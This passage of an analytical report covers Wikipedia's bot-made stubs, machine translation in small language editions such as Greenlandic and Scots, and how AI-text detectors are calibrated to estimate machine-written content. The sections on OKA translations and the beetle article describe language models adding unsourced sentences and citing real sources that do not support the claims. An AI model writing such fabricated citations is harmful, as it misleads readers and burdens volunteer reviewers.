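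Choess, an editor who commented on The ed17's report, argued that mass-generated stubs discourage readers. Someone who searches for an obscure lake and lands on a page generated from a place-name database learns only which map the lake is on, and probably knew that already. After a few such visits, the reader stops clicking. Choess feared that people would learn to expect nothing from Wikipedia's species articles, and suggested that a bot should write a stub only when an editor had something to add to it. Readers would lose little, since software can show them the bare facts from Wikidata on request.

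Johansson is right that coverage is biased because volunteers write about what interests them, but a bot's choice of subjects is biased in a different way. In 2013 the Oxford Internet Institute found that 79% of the Volapük edition's articles were tied to a location, compared with 12% to 20% in most editions. Meira's selection depended on which lists of towns he could find, not on what interested volunteers.

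These disputes produced little evidence that stubs grew into fuller articles, beyond a few cases like Rambot's article on Syracuse. Choess saw no perceptible growth. Vermont, an administrator who works across editions, told Wilson that the mass of stubs had "disincentivized article creation". That is plausible, because starting a new article is more satisfying than adding a paragraph to a bot's, but Vermont offered no measurements.

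Supporters found the objection about upkeep hardest to answer. The Cebuano edition has about 25,000 articles for every active user and Waray about 16,000, compared with fewer than 600 in the Swedish edition. At one minute per article, a Cebuano editor would need more than 400 hours to go through their share once. Irvin Sto. Tomas, who works with other Philippine-language editions, told Phiddian that a small group of local editors had been trying to improve the Cebuano pages, but that there was too much work for volunteers alone.

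A bot can repair articles that a bot has made. Johansson used Lsjbot this way, and it works well for a wrong column or a clumsy sentence. But such repairs depend on the operator staying, and Johansson has since retired his bot. They also depend on the database. Kaldari, another commenter, complained that the bots' species lists included every species anyone had ever described, whether or not biologists still accepted it. Biologists keep revising their classifications, so such pages go out of date, often after other editions have copied them.

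### Article counts and the depth measure

Wikipedia's editors had always compared editions by number of articles. While people wrote the articles, an edition with twice as many had usually taken about twice as much work. That stopped being true when articles could be generated from templates. According to Pew Research Center, the Cebuano edition had 6.1 million articles in January 2025, more than German (3.0 million) and French (2.7 million) combined. The Swedish edition, even after its deletions, ranks fifth by articles but was 24th by visits in 2026.

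Meira himself proposed one of the better alternatives the day after the first Volapük debate ended. His list ranks editions by the length of their articles on a fixed set of subjects that every Wikipedia should cover. Articles on a hundred thousand French and Italian towns add nothing to an edition's score, but an edition can still score well with long, bad articles.

Depth, the other alternative, was meant to give a low score to editions full of untouched stubs, and in 2014 most such editions scored low. But the first term of the formula, edits per article, includes edits by bots as well as by people. SmeiraBot made over 1,150,000 edits, about ten for every article in the Volapük edition at the time. In early 2020 the Cebuano edition had about 5.5 edits per article, and without Lsjbot's edits it would have had about one.

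A worse problem is that the number of articles is in the denominator twice, so an edition can raise its depth enormously by deleting things. Take the invented edition of 100,000 articles, 80,000 of them a bot's, with 800,000 edits, and suppose that it has 50,000 other pages:

| | Edits per article | Other pages per article | Share of pages that aren't articles | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the bot's stubs | 8 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 1.3 |
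| After deleting them, and their edits | 36 | 2.5 | 0.714 | 64 |

Depth rises almost fiftyfold, though nobody has improved the 20,000 articles that remain. The Volapük edition's depth also rose when its bot articles were removed, from 15 in July 2022 to 277 in January 2023, about three times the German edition's score of 90 in 2014. The Volapük score has since dropped to 77.

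## What has machine translation done to small language editions?

A translated article has an advantage over a bot's stub, because people wrote the original and usually gave sources for it. Editors also have plenty to translate. Zhu and Walker looked at the most-read 5% of English articles in 2024 and found that most other large editions had only about 5% to 13% of them. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation introduced Content Translation, a tool for translating articles from one edition to another. By late 2024 editors had used it to create more than two million articles, about a third as many as the English edition has.

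Zhu and Walker followed translations into 132 languages and found far more articles with no loss of quality. A September 2025 MIT Technology Review investigation found editions in several small languages full of machine-made errors. Both findings about machine translation are probably right, though they seem contradictory, because the researchers and the journalists looked at different editions in different years and judged quality differently.

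### What changed when Google Translate arrived

Content Translation shows the original article beside a draft translation. The software handles the formatting, links and footnotes, and the editor should correct the wording before publishing. If an editor leaves too much of the machine translation unchanged, the tool shows a warning and can block publication. Editors don't always understand these warnings. The limit depends on how much of the text they change, so someone who can't read the language could presumably get past it by making incorrect changes.

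At first the drafts came from Apertium and Yandex, two translation systems that were not very accurate. In January 2019 the Foundation added Google Translate, which covered more languages and by then translated whole sentences at once. Google's researchers had reported that this method reduced errors by 55% to 85% in major language pairs.

Zhu and Walker treated the change as a natural experiment, an event that happens to sort subjects into groups much as a planned experiment would. Google Translate already supported some languages and not others, for reasons unrelated to Wikipedia. In their sample, 78 editions got Google Translate in January 2019 and another 12 got it between June 2019 and August 2020. The remaining 42 still didn't have it when the data ended in December 2020, so they served as a control group. The data began in January 2017 and covered 540,488 translated articles.

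Zhu and Walker estimated what each edition would have published without Google Translate, because a before-and-after comparison would have credited Google with any growth that was coming anyway. They arranged the monthly totals in a grid, with a row for each of the 132 languages and a column for each of the 48 months. They blanked out the cells where Google Translate was available and used the other cells to estimate what the blanked-out totals would have been without it. In an invented example, an edition published 100 translations a month in 2018 and 230 a month in late 2020. If the estimate for late 2020 without Google is 110, the effect is 120 translations a month.

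The effect averaged 71.2 extra articles per edition per month. In the last six months it reached 119 extra articles, a 139% increase on the earlier average of 85.4 articles a month. Zhu and Walker emphasise the 139% figure, but the increase over the whole period was about 83%. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if Google Translate had arrived six months earlier and found no significant effect, as one would hope. The share of translations made without any machine help fell from about 20% to less than 10%.

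The new translations seemed no worse than the old ones. Editors deleted a smaller share of the translations made after January 2019 than of those made before. The average score from Wikimedia's software, which rates articles on features such as length, sections, images and density of references, rose by 0.02. Old and new translations both settled at 80 to 90 views a month, while the median Wikipedia article gets 10 to 20.

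The translations attracted new readers too. Together, an original and its translation received about 1.6 times as many views as the original had received alone. Zhu and Walker estimated the total gain at 12.3 million page views over two years. Their formula counts only one month of views for each extra article, so the true figure is probably several times higher.

Large editions gained much more than small ones. Zhu and Walker ranked editions by active editors, existing articles and readers. On each ranking, the top tenth gained three to four times as much as editions in the middle and more than ten times as much as the smallest. The top tenth gained 275 more articles a month than the bottom tenth. Large editions also gained more relative to their size. Zhu and Walker describe these as correlations, which don't prove that having more editors caused the larger gains.

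Zhu and Walker tested whether the small editions gained less because Google translates their languages badly. They found about the same effect whether Google's translations into a language were good or poor, which they take as evidence that a community's resources matter more than the software. The finding also implies, less comfortably, that poor translations did not put people off publishing them.

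A few translations can also make up a large part of a small edition. In 2017 and 2018, before Google Translate arrived, translated articles made up 15% to 20% of the Lao, Punjabi and Hakka Chinese editions. The Spanish edition received the most translations in the sample, about 45,000, but it was so large that they made up only a small part of it.

Editors favored biographies of women, who are the subjects of 17.7% of English Wikipedia's biographies but 37.2% of those translated after the change. They did much less for poorly covered places. Articles about sub-Saharan Africa increased by only 0.4 a month, about what random selection would have produced. English also became more dominant as a source, rising from 68% to 81% of all translations.

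### Greenlandic, Inuktitut and four African languages

Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took charge of the Greenlandic Wikipedia around 2021. According to MIT Technology Review, he began by deleting almost everything in it. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Nearly all the articles came from people who did not speak the language, many of whom had used machine translation.

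*Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* traces the bad text first to experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later to AI tools such as Google Translate. Most articles were either very short or unintelligible. The edition's only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to keep finding and deleting such pages, and there was nobody to take over. The edition had hardly grown in five years, so the bad pages were arriving slowly rather than all at once as in the Cebuano edition, but there were still enough to keep the administrator busy.

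MIT Technology Review also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a related language of northern Canada. It estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles there were uncorrected machine translations.

The volunteers' estimates are rough. Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample, and people who spend their time repairing bad pages may overestimate how common such pages are. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a study of how different editions present the same subjects, gives the estimates some support. It checked 889 articles for signs of Content Translation or heavy bot involvement and found them in 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 15% for Hindi, 13% for Vietnamese and no more than 7% for most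 European editions.

That puts Swahili within the range the volunteers gave, but the two figures measure different things. The researchers established how people had made the articles, and some of the translations may be good. They could also have missed text translated on another website and pasted in, because only Content Translation leaves a tag. The researchers chose the articles' subjects for their study, so the proportion might differ for Swahili Wikipedia as a whole.

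Bad pages can do more damage in small languages than in English because there is often little else to read online. Learners may take the mistakes for correct usage, and developers may use the pages to train language software.

### Why the deletion rate missed the problem

An article gets deleted only if somebody recognises that it is bad. Before Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition, a low deletion rate would have made its translations look excellent. Once he started deleting them, the rate would have risen sharply, although the text had not changed.

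Zhu and Walker also combined the deletions from all languages into one monthly rate, because the figures for small editions jumped around too much to be useful separately. In 2017 and 2018, 50 editions received 95% of the translations. The other 82 editions in the sample received 5% between them. The table uses those shares with invented deletion rates:

| Editions | Share of translations | Deleted before | Deleted after |
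|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 that received most | 95% | 4% | 3% |
| The other 82 | 5% | 4% | 20% |
| All 132 together | 100% | 4% | 3.85% |

The combined rate falls even though the 82 smaller editions delete five times as large a share of their translations. In practice, their rate might not rise at all, since many of them have nobody who could delete a translation.

The quality score has a different weakness. Wikimedia designed it to work in any language, so it relies on features that software can count without understanding the text, and Content Translation copies many of those features from the original. An article with five sections, two pictures and 30 footnotes would get much the same score whether its text was good Greenlandic or gibberish. The small rise in scores might come from the growing share of translations made from English, if English articles tend to be longer and have more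 references than those in other editions.

Zhu and Walker may also have excluded some of the small editions that somebody had just filled with translations. They left out editions that received fewer than 20 translations in four years, and any edition where one month's total was more than 20 times its usual level, since that suggested a bot or an organised campaign. The second rule was reasonable, because a single campaign could have distorted the averages, but a small edition reaches that limit much more easily. If an edition usually gets three translations a month, one enthusiast who publishes 61 is enough to exclude it. An edition that usually gets 900 would need more than 18,000.

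The data also stop at the end of 2020, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Google did not add Greenlandic or Inuktitut to its translator until 2024, so if either language's edition was in the sample, it was in the control group. The records cover only Content Translation, so they leave out anything that people translated elsewhere and pasted in.

I think Zhu and Walker's good results are convincing for the large and medium-sized editions, which received most of the translations and had people to check them. They are much weaker evidence about the smallest editions. The best evidence there comes from people who have read the articles, and in the cases above, most of what they report is bad. Nobody has yet asked fluent speakers to grade random samples of translated articles from many small editions. That would do more than another deletion count to show how widespread the problem is.

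### Scots Wikipedia

One person damaged the Scots edition just as badly without machine translation. In August 2020 news outlets revealed that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written nearly 23,000 of its articles. Most of the text was English respelled to look Scottish, with little regard for Scots grammar or vocabulary. Robert McColl Millar, a linguist at the University of Aberdeen, said the articles showed very limited knowledge of the language, old or modern.

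About 1.5 million people in Scotland say they can speak Scots, so many people could have spotted the problem, but too few of them were editing. Some outsiders had noticed something odd. By 2014 one Wikipedia editor had proposed closing the edition because they thought it was a practical joke, but the articles stayed up for years afterward.

After the story was in the news, Scots speakers and editors from other Wikipedias reviewed the articles together and deleted most of the teenager's work. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021, and has 34,043 today. The Greenlandic edition had no similar group of helpers, and the Language Committee saw a negative attitude towards the project in Greenland.

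So this kind of damage can happen without machine translation. In both editions, people wrote in a language they didn't know, and almost no one who knew the language was checking their work. Translation software makes this easier. The teenager spent years working in one language, while someone with a translation program can produce articles in a dozen languages in an afternoon and may not be able to read any of them.

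Restricting the translation tool would probably only partly solve the problem. It would slow down people who don't know the language, but also the few who do, for whom a rough draft may save a lot of typing. Requiring a fluent speaker to approve each translation would be more precise, but an edition like the Greenlandic one would then publish almost nothing.

### Translation by language models

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles, used ordinary machine translation at first and later switched to language models. Its 80 translators published 10,000 articles in three years, about half of them in Spanish and Portuguese. These are large editions, but the project is useful here because many people can read and check the translations.

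In March 2026, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* described errors that English Wikipedia's editors had found in AI translations. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but when Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer editor, looked it up, the page didn't mention the family. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained whole paragraphs that cited unrelated material. Other translations had swapped sources or added sentences with no source. Lebleu had checked only the first few translations on a list, so these were not the worst examples from a long search.

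When a conventional translation program gets a sentence wrong, a reviewer can compare it with the original. A language model can also add a sentence that has no counterpart in the original. That sentence may read well and carry a convincing footnote, so the reviewer has to compare the whole article with the original and then look up the sources. These checks are easy to neglect when the English is fluent, whereas the Greenlandic nonsense was obvious to anyone who knew the language.

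OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, gives his side in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026). In the most serious case, he writes, the translator chose to add material that wasn't in the original, and the AI draft made that bad decision easier to miss. He sees more risk in translators filling gaps than in translation itself. He may be right about this case, but a false footnote misleads readers whether a person or a model supplied it.

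Zimmermann also reports a late-2025 OKA study of 119 articles in ten language pairs. Translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publishing it. Of their corrections, 74% dealt with problems that the AI had introduced and 26% with weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning. He reasonably concludes that nobody should publish such text without review. But the 26% favours translation, since a careful translator reads every sentence closely and finds mistakes that other readers missed.

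His other main argument is that editors had flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for problems like these. Like a deletion rate, this figure includes only problems in articles that editors examined, and few people compare a translation's footnotes with the books they cite. Lebleu's check suggests that the real rate may be higher, although a handful of articles is too few to give a percentage.

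A more specific worry is that translators have too little time to check their work. OKA's study covered 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours per article. 404 Media found a job advertisement offering $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of five to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. At nine hours each, a full-time translator would finish four or five. Someone who published 20 would have two hours for each, including the time to look up sources. Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA pays by the hour and has no fixed quota, and that some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the time spent.

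OKA has since told its translators to keep a sentence only if they have personally checked that its sources support it. It is also testing a second language model that compares each translation with its original, and it is considering peer review before publication. The comparison could catch added sentences, but not footnotes that were already wrong in the original. English Wikipedia's editors decided to block OKA translators who repeatedly add claims that their sources don't support, but the edition's general ban on language-model text still exempts translation.

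Korean Wikipedia better shows what a smaller community can do with a language model when its editors know the language. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studies WikiVault, a tool that a Korean editor developed with support from the local Wikimedia organisation. Editors mainly use it to translate articles from English. A language model translates the text, and other software finds the Korean versions of links and templates and tidies up the result. The tool follows Korean Wikipedia's conventions, such as its plain, non-honorific style. An editor then revises the draft, and every edit made with the tool carries a tag.

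Only 55 editors used WikiVault in its first ten months, but with its help they created 11.1% of the edition's new articles and 27.0% of all the content that people added. These articles were longer than others and more people read them. Although the users were fluent and most were experienced, they began to produce text faster than the community could review it, so editors organised extra reviewing and eventually limited use of the tool. Unlike the Greenlandic community, the Korean community could recognise the problem and respond to it. The tags must have helped, since reviewers could use them to find every article that needed checking.

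Editors also found that a translation carries over English Wikipedia's decisions about what to include and how to present it. Korean editors changed some of these decisions and put effort into Korean subjects that WikiVault could not easily help with. An edition with two or three active editors has much less opportunity to do the same. As of the end of 2020, 81% of translations were from English, so small editions might become partial copies of the English one.

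*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* includes a limited test of whether translated and bot-made articles make language editions more alike. The researchers recalculated their measure of how differently the editions presented the same religious subjects, leaving out the articles they had linked to bots or Content Translation. The average fell from +0.034 to +0.032, so those articles were not making the editions look more alike. But they were only 13.3% of the articles checked across all languages, so the average could easily hide a larger effect in Swahili, where the share was three times as high.

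## How much new text is written by machines, and how is it measured?

Korean editors can count the articles made with WikiVault because the tool tags them. For untagged chatbot text, researchers rely on AI detectors, programs that estimate from the writing whether a language model produced it. Detectors make mistakes, but researchers can correct the totals if they know roughly how often this happens. The best estimates so far are that machines wrote about 5% of new English Wikipedia articles in 2024, and between a third and a half of new English-language pages on the wider web since 2025.

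### How researchers calibrate a detector

Some detectors learn from examples. Their developers train a model on many texts labelled "human" or "machine" until it can tell them apart. Pangram, a commercial detector that also has an open version, works this way. Other detectors, called zero-shot, need no labelled examples and measure how predictable a text is. Language models write by choosing likely words, so their prose tends to be unsurprising to other language models. Binoculars, a free zero-shot detector, computes

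score = log perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to one model. Cross-perplexity measures how surprising that model's predictions are to a second model at the same points in the text. Dividing perplexity by cross-perplexity adjusts for unusual subjects, which make text more surprising whoever wrote it. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

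Someone still has to choose the score below which an article is flagged. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set this cut-off using articles from before March 2022, when the GPT-3.5 models that led to ChatGPT came out. Language models had written almost none of those articles, so practically every flag on them was a false alarm. The researchers chose a cut-off that flagged about 1% of the old articles, then applied it to new ones. This works even when a detector's scoring method is secret, as with GPTZero, the other detector they used.

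But the old text has to resemble the new text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set the open version of Pangram to flag 1% of the human writing in a collection of test documents. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page layouts triggered the detector more than the prose did.

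The commercial version flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged no student work from before ChatGPT. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) tried to get Pangram to flag human writing by testing 1,226 pre-2020 passages from the forum LessWrong, and it flagged none. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.24%, which is far below 4.5%.

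### From the flagged share to the true share

Call the share of articles that a detector flags *f*, and the share that machines really wrote *p*. FPR is the false-positive rate, the fraction of human articles that the detector wrongly flags. TPR is the true-positive rate, the fraction of machine-written articles that it correctly flags. The flagged articles are a mixture of the two:

f = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

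Subtracting FPR from both sides gives f − FPR = p × (TPR − FPR), and therefore

p = (f − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and also use it for medical screening tests. Suppose a detector flags 5% of new articles, with a false positive rate of 1% and an assumed true positive rate of 90%. The true share is then (5% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or about 4.5%.

In a batch of 10,000 articles, machines would have written about 449. The detector would flag 404 of these and about 96 of the 9,551 human ones, or 500 in total. This is close to the true number because the machine-written articles it misses partly offset the human ones it flags. But almost one flagged article in five was written by a person, so a flag alone is weak evidence against any particular editor. Instructors who work with Wiki Education treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student. Some flags came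 from machine-written text already in the article the student was editing.

The next table shows how much the assumed error rates matter.

| Flagged share | FPR 1%, TPR 90% | FPR 1%, TPR 60% | FPR 3%, TPR 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 21.3% | 32.2% | 19.5% |

When a detector flags few articles, a false alarm rate just a couple of percentage points higher can halve the estimate of how many are machine-written. False alarms hardly matter when it flags many, and the main uncertainty is then how many machine-written articles it misses. Researchers can measure false alarms on text that predates language models, but they have no comparable collection of real articles known to be machine-written on which to measure misses.

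### New articles on Wikipedia

Brooks and colleagues made the first estimate for Wikipedia. They collected 2,909 English articles of at least 100 words created in August 2024, and 2,965 from before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36%. They subtracted 1 percentage point for false alarms and reported the remaining 4.36% as a lower bound. This is equivalent to setting the denominator of the correction formula to 1, which assumes that the detector catches every machine-written article and never raises a false alarm. The real denominator is smaller, so the true share would be higher.

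The researchers did not estimate the true positive rate. That would have meant imitating all the ways editors might use a language model, with different models, instructions and amounts of human rewriting.

The overlap between the two detectors allows a rough estimate of how many new articles were machine-written. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles and Binoculars flagged 96, including 45 that both flagged. On the old articles, GPTZero raised 39 false alarms (1.3%, slightly more than intended) and Binoculars raised 31, with no article flagged by both. At those rates, about 38 of GPTZero's flags on the new articles and 30 of Binoculars' would be false, leaving 118 and 66 real ones. GPTZero caught 45 of Binoculars' 66, or 68%. If it caught the same proportion of all machine-written articles, there were about 173 of them, or 6% of the new articles.

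Even that may be too low, because 68% probably overstates how much machine text GPTZero catches. Visokay and colleagues found that machine text missed by one detector is more likely than average to get past another.

Another possible problem is that the old articles had gone through years of editing and the new ones had not. Brooks and colleagues found that the detectors scored heavily edited old articles as slightly more machine-written. If anything, the comparison exaggerates the false-alarm rate and makes the final estimate too low.

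The researchers found smaller shares in German, French and Italian, but those figures are less reliable. GPTZero was not built for German or Italian, and Binoculars misses more machine-written text outside English. In the Italian edition, a single contributor had translated 57 of the articles that Binoculars flagged from French. Detectors can flag machine translation as well as chatbot prose, so in an edition with many translations the flagged share partly measures the machine translation described in the previous section.

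Later figures for the English edition are much higher. Lebleu co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers look for machine-written text. In October 2026, Lebleu told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that about 20% of new articles and drafts had been flagged at the end of 2025, and 15% to 16% in early 2026. A Taiwanese news report on the interview, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), adds that volunteers use detectors only as an aid, because detectors raise false alarms and miss some machine text.

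The 2024 study covered only articles, while Lebleu's figures also include drafts, so comparing them doesn't show that machine writing quadrupled after August 2024. Many drafts come from newcomers, and some never become articles. Newcomers can use machine writing far more than regular contributors do. On LessWrong, Ruby sampled 80 posts from each group in 2026, and Pangram flagged 74% of the newcomers' submissions but only 6% of the established users' posts. Two years earlier the figures had been 16% and 3%.

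A combined figure can also fall without anybody changing how they write. Suppose 5% of 1,000 new articles and 35% of 1,000 drafts are flagged, for a combined share of 20%. If the next month brings as many articles but only 540 drafts, and each group is flagged at the same rate as before, the combined share drops to 15.5%. English Wikipedia's stricter rules may have contributed to the actual fall, but whether they did can't be determined from the combined share.

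### What detectors miss

Researchers long tested detectors mainly on complete articles that a model had written from a one-line request, but Wikipedia's editors more often use a model for part of an article. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on three such tasks: writing the first paragraph of a new section, summarising an article for its introduction, and rewording a biased passage neutrally. It contains 101,940 human and machine texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The human texts for the first two tasks come from versions of articles that predate ChatGPT.

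The researchers also gave the models better instructions than most earlier tests had. For the new paragraphs, they supplied relevant material from the web and questions the text should answer. In English, the score for factual agreement with the human paragraph rose to 0.38, from 0.06 when the models were given only the article and section titles. The generated paragraphs resembled human writing more closely, which made them harder to detect.

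Detectors trained on examples classified an average of 78% of the texts correctly, and zero-shot detectors 58%. If half the texts were human-written, guessing would get about 50%. On such a test, a detector with 78% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch 57% of the machine texts. When 5% of texts are flagged, using 57% in the formula instead of 90% raises the estimated machine-written share from 4.5% to 7.1%. A zero-shot detector with 58% accuracy and the same false-alarm rate would catch only 17%, and the estimate would be 25%.

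The last figure is too high to be a credible estimate for Wikipedia, because a complete article gives a detector more text to analyze than a reworded sentence does. But it shows that a TPR of 90% is an optimistic assumption, at least for text that editors add to existing articles. Brooks and colleagues looked only at new articles, and counted only those that GPTZero classified as entirely AI-written. Nobody has a good estimate of how many of the paragraphs added to older articles are written by AI.

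Newer detectors can do better on mixed documents. Visokay and colleagues tested several on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model's help. The model had typically supplied about three quarters of the words. The open version of Pangram flagged 94% of these texts, compared with 34% for Binoculars. However, Pangram's detectors also flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which the model had written less than a quarter of the text. A count based on these detectors could therefore include articles in which an editor used a chatbot only to tidy a paragraph, which English Wikipedia's guideline allows, along with articles pasted in whole from a chatbot.

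### Estimates for the wider web

Most estimates for the web use Common Crawl, an archive of public pages that a nonprofit collects roughly once a month. The archive is also one of the main sources of training text for language models.

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing firm Graphite, estimates that 35.9% of newly published English articles were mainly machine-written a year after ChatGPT's launch, 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% in early 2026. A 2026 study by Dolezal and colleagues, as summarised by Visokay and colleagues, estimates that by mid-2025 about 35% of new English pages in the Internet Archive were written by a model or by people with a model's help.

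Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages of any age from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. It found signs of substantial machine writing or editing in 10% of the latest sample. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch, the share was 35%, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*.

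Visokay and colleagues used the largest sample, 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls. Of the four teams, only they corrected for both false alarms and misses.

| Study | Pages counted | Detector | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles | Average detector score | 49.9%, early 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Pangram | 35%, mid-2025 |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | Open Pangram | 35%, 2026 |
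| Pew Research Center | All English pages | Open Pangram | 10%, July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of 500 characters or more | Open Pangram and Binoculars | 32.8%, August 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, in all languages | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars where there is English | 23.6%, August 2026 |

The figures for new pages agree fairly well. Graphite's is probably the highest because it counts only articles and list-style articles, which are easy to produce with a chatbot. Briefly's *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds* describes how Graphite tested its detector, Surfer, in an earlier study, using articles it had generated itself and articles from before ChatGPT. A detector may well do better on a company's own test articles than on everything that websites publish.

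The two figures for all English pages, 10% and 32.8%, are harder to reconcile, since both studies relied mainly on the same open version of Pangram. Correcting for the detector's errors explains little of the gap. Pew Research Center found that the detector flagged 1.09% of .com pages from early 2021, a fair estimate of its false-alarm rate there. If it wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and catches 72% of machine-written ones, the share it caught in one collection of English machine text, then flagging 10% of pages implies that about 13% are machine-written.

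The choice of pages explains more of the difference. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which left only 58% of the pages in the archive. They calculate that the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they included the shorter ones, which is still more than Pew's 10%. Different cut-offs for flagging a page could account for some of the rest, because Visokay and colleagues' version of the detector flagged 5.2% of old .com pages, almost five times Pew's rate.

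Visokay and colleagues give a range of 22.9% to 24.4% around their overall estimate, but this range understates the uncertainty. When detectors flag more text, either machine text has increased or the detectors are raising more false alarms, and their scores alone can't fully separate the two. The researchers assumed that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021. In a small trial where they let the false-alarm rate drift gradually, the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%.

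Their second detector, Binoculars, was little help on ordinary web pages. It had caught between 34% and 73% of machine text in the various test collections, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Pangram flagged. The researchers conclude that Binoculars misses most machine text on the web. That is plausible, but the same numbers could mean that more of Pangram's flags are wrong. They ran the commercial version of Pangram, which has a very low false-alarm rate, only on pages from before 2022. Running it on a few thousand recent pages would be a useful check.

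Their estimate for pages without English, 17.0%, is weaker still. The open detector caught only 36% of machine text in a test covering eight languages other than English, so each correct flag has to represent nearly three machine-written pages. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test collections included. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4%. It is also an average that may not apply to any one language, and there is no usable figure for a language like Greenlandic.

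Both large studies find much less machine text on government and university sites than on commercial ones. Pew Research Center flagged 9.35% of .com pages in early 2026 and 0.76% of .gov pages, though the .gov figure represents only five of 669 pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5% and 5.8%, respectively. Public bodies vary widely, however. Brooks and colleagues also ran GPTZero on press releases from United Nations country teams, and the flagged share rose from 1.6% in 2022 to 12.5% in 2023 and as much as 20% in 2024.

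### Pages published and pages read

The machine-written share of new pages can move differently from the machine-written share of all pages. Graphite finds that the share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that the share of all pages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before.

Suppose the web has 1,000 old pages written by people and gains 200 a year, half of them written by machines. After one year machines have written 8.3% of all pages, after two 14.3% and after three 18.8%. Their share of all pages keeps rising even though their share of new pages stays the same. But it rises more slowly each year, so a plateau in the machine-written share of new articles can't by itself explain the acceleration. Websites may be rewriting old pages with language models, or producing more machine-written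 pages that aren't articles, such as product descriptions. Changes in the detectors' accuracy could also contribute.

None of these shares measures how much machine text people read. The closest substitute is PageRank, a score based on how many links a site receives and how well linked the linking sites are. It can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on the site. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the most central sites by this score contained machine text, compared with 27.5% on the least central. The top group includes Wikimedia's sites, and the bottom group is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages.

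The paper doesn't report a total weighted by PageRank, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Averaged over all the crawls, the top group has 4% of the pages but accounts for 30% of the random reader's time. Weighting each group's estimate by its share of that time puts the random reader on pages with machine text between 16% and 21% of the time, a little below the 23.6% of pages that contain it.

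Real readers mostly arrive through search engines and apps, and the gap may be wider for them. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) cites another Graphite study that found machine-written articles do far worse in search than human ones. Graphite suggests this is why publishers stopped increasing their share of machine-written articles in 2025. Low readership did not hold back Wikipedia's template bots in the same way, because their operators weren't paid per visit. A company that trains a language model on Common Crawl also collects pages whether or not anyone reads them.

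## How reliable are articles written by language models?

Detectors estimate whether a machine wrote an article, but somebody has to check the cited sources to find out whether readers can trust it. People who have done this with chatbot text repeatedly find fluent prose that cites real sources for claims those sources don't contain.

Volunteers found an example in the English article on *Estola albosignata*, a longhorn beetle. According to 林, an AI-written passage there cited real but irrelevant German and French works. The French one was about a different organism. To discover this, someone had to find the works and understand enough German and French to see that they didn't support the text.

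The article now has three short sentences on the beetle's family, its description by Stephan von Breuning in 1940 and its presence in Brazil. A template bot might have written much the same. The text is dull, but a reader can check all of it against one catalogue entry.

Nobody can check chatbot prose against a single record, and it lacks the broken grammar that reveals poor machine translation. Editors used to take coherent writing as a sign that a contributor knew the subject. At a Wiki Education panel in September 2026, the organization's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said that AI "really breaks down those signals".

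The order of work probably explains why language models sometimes cite sources that do not exist or do not support the text. A careful editor reads a source and then writes down what it contains, so the footnote shows where the claim came from. A language model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then add a reference that suits the subject. If the model can search the web, the reference is more likely to exist, but the sentence still may not come from it.

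### Wiki Education's check of 178 articles

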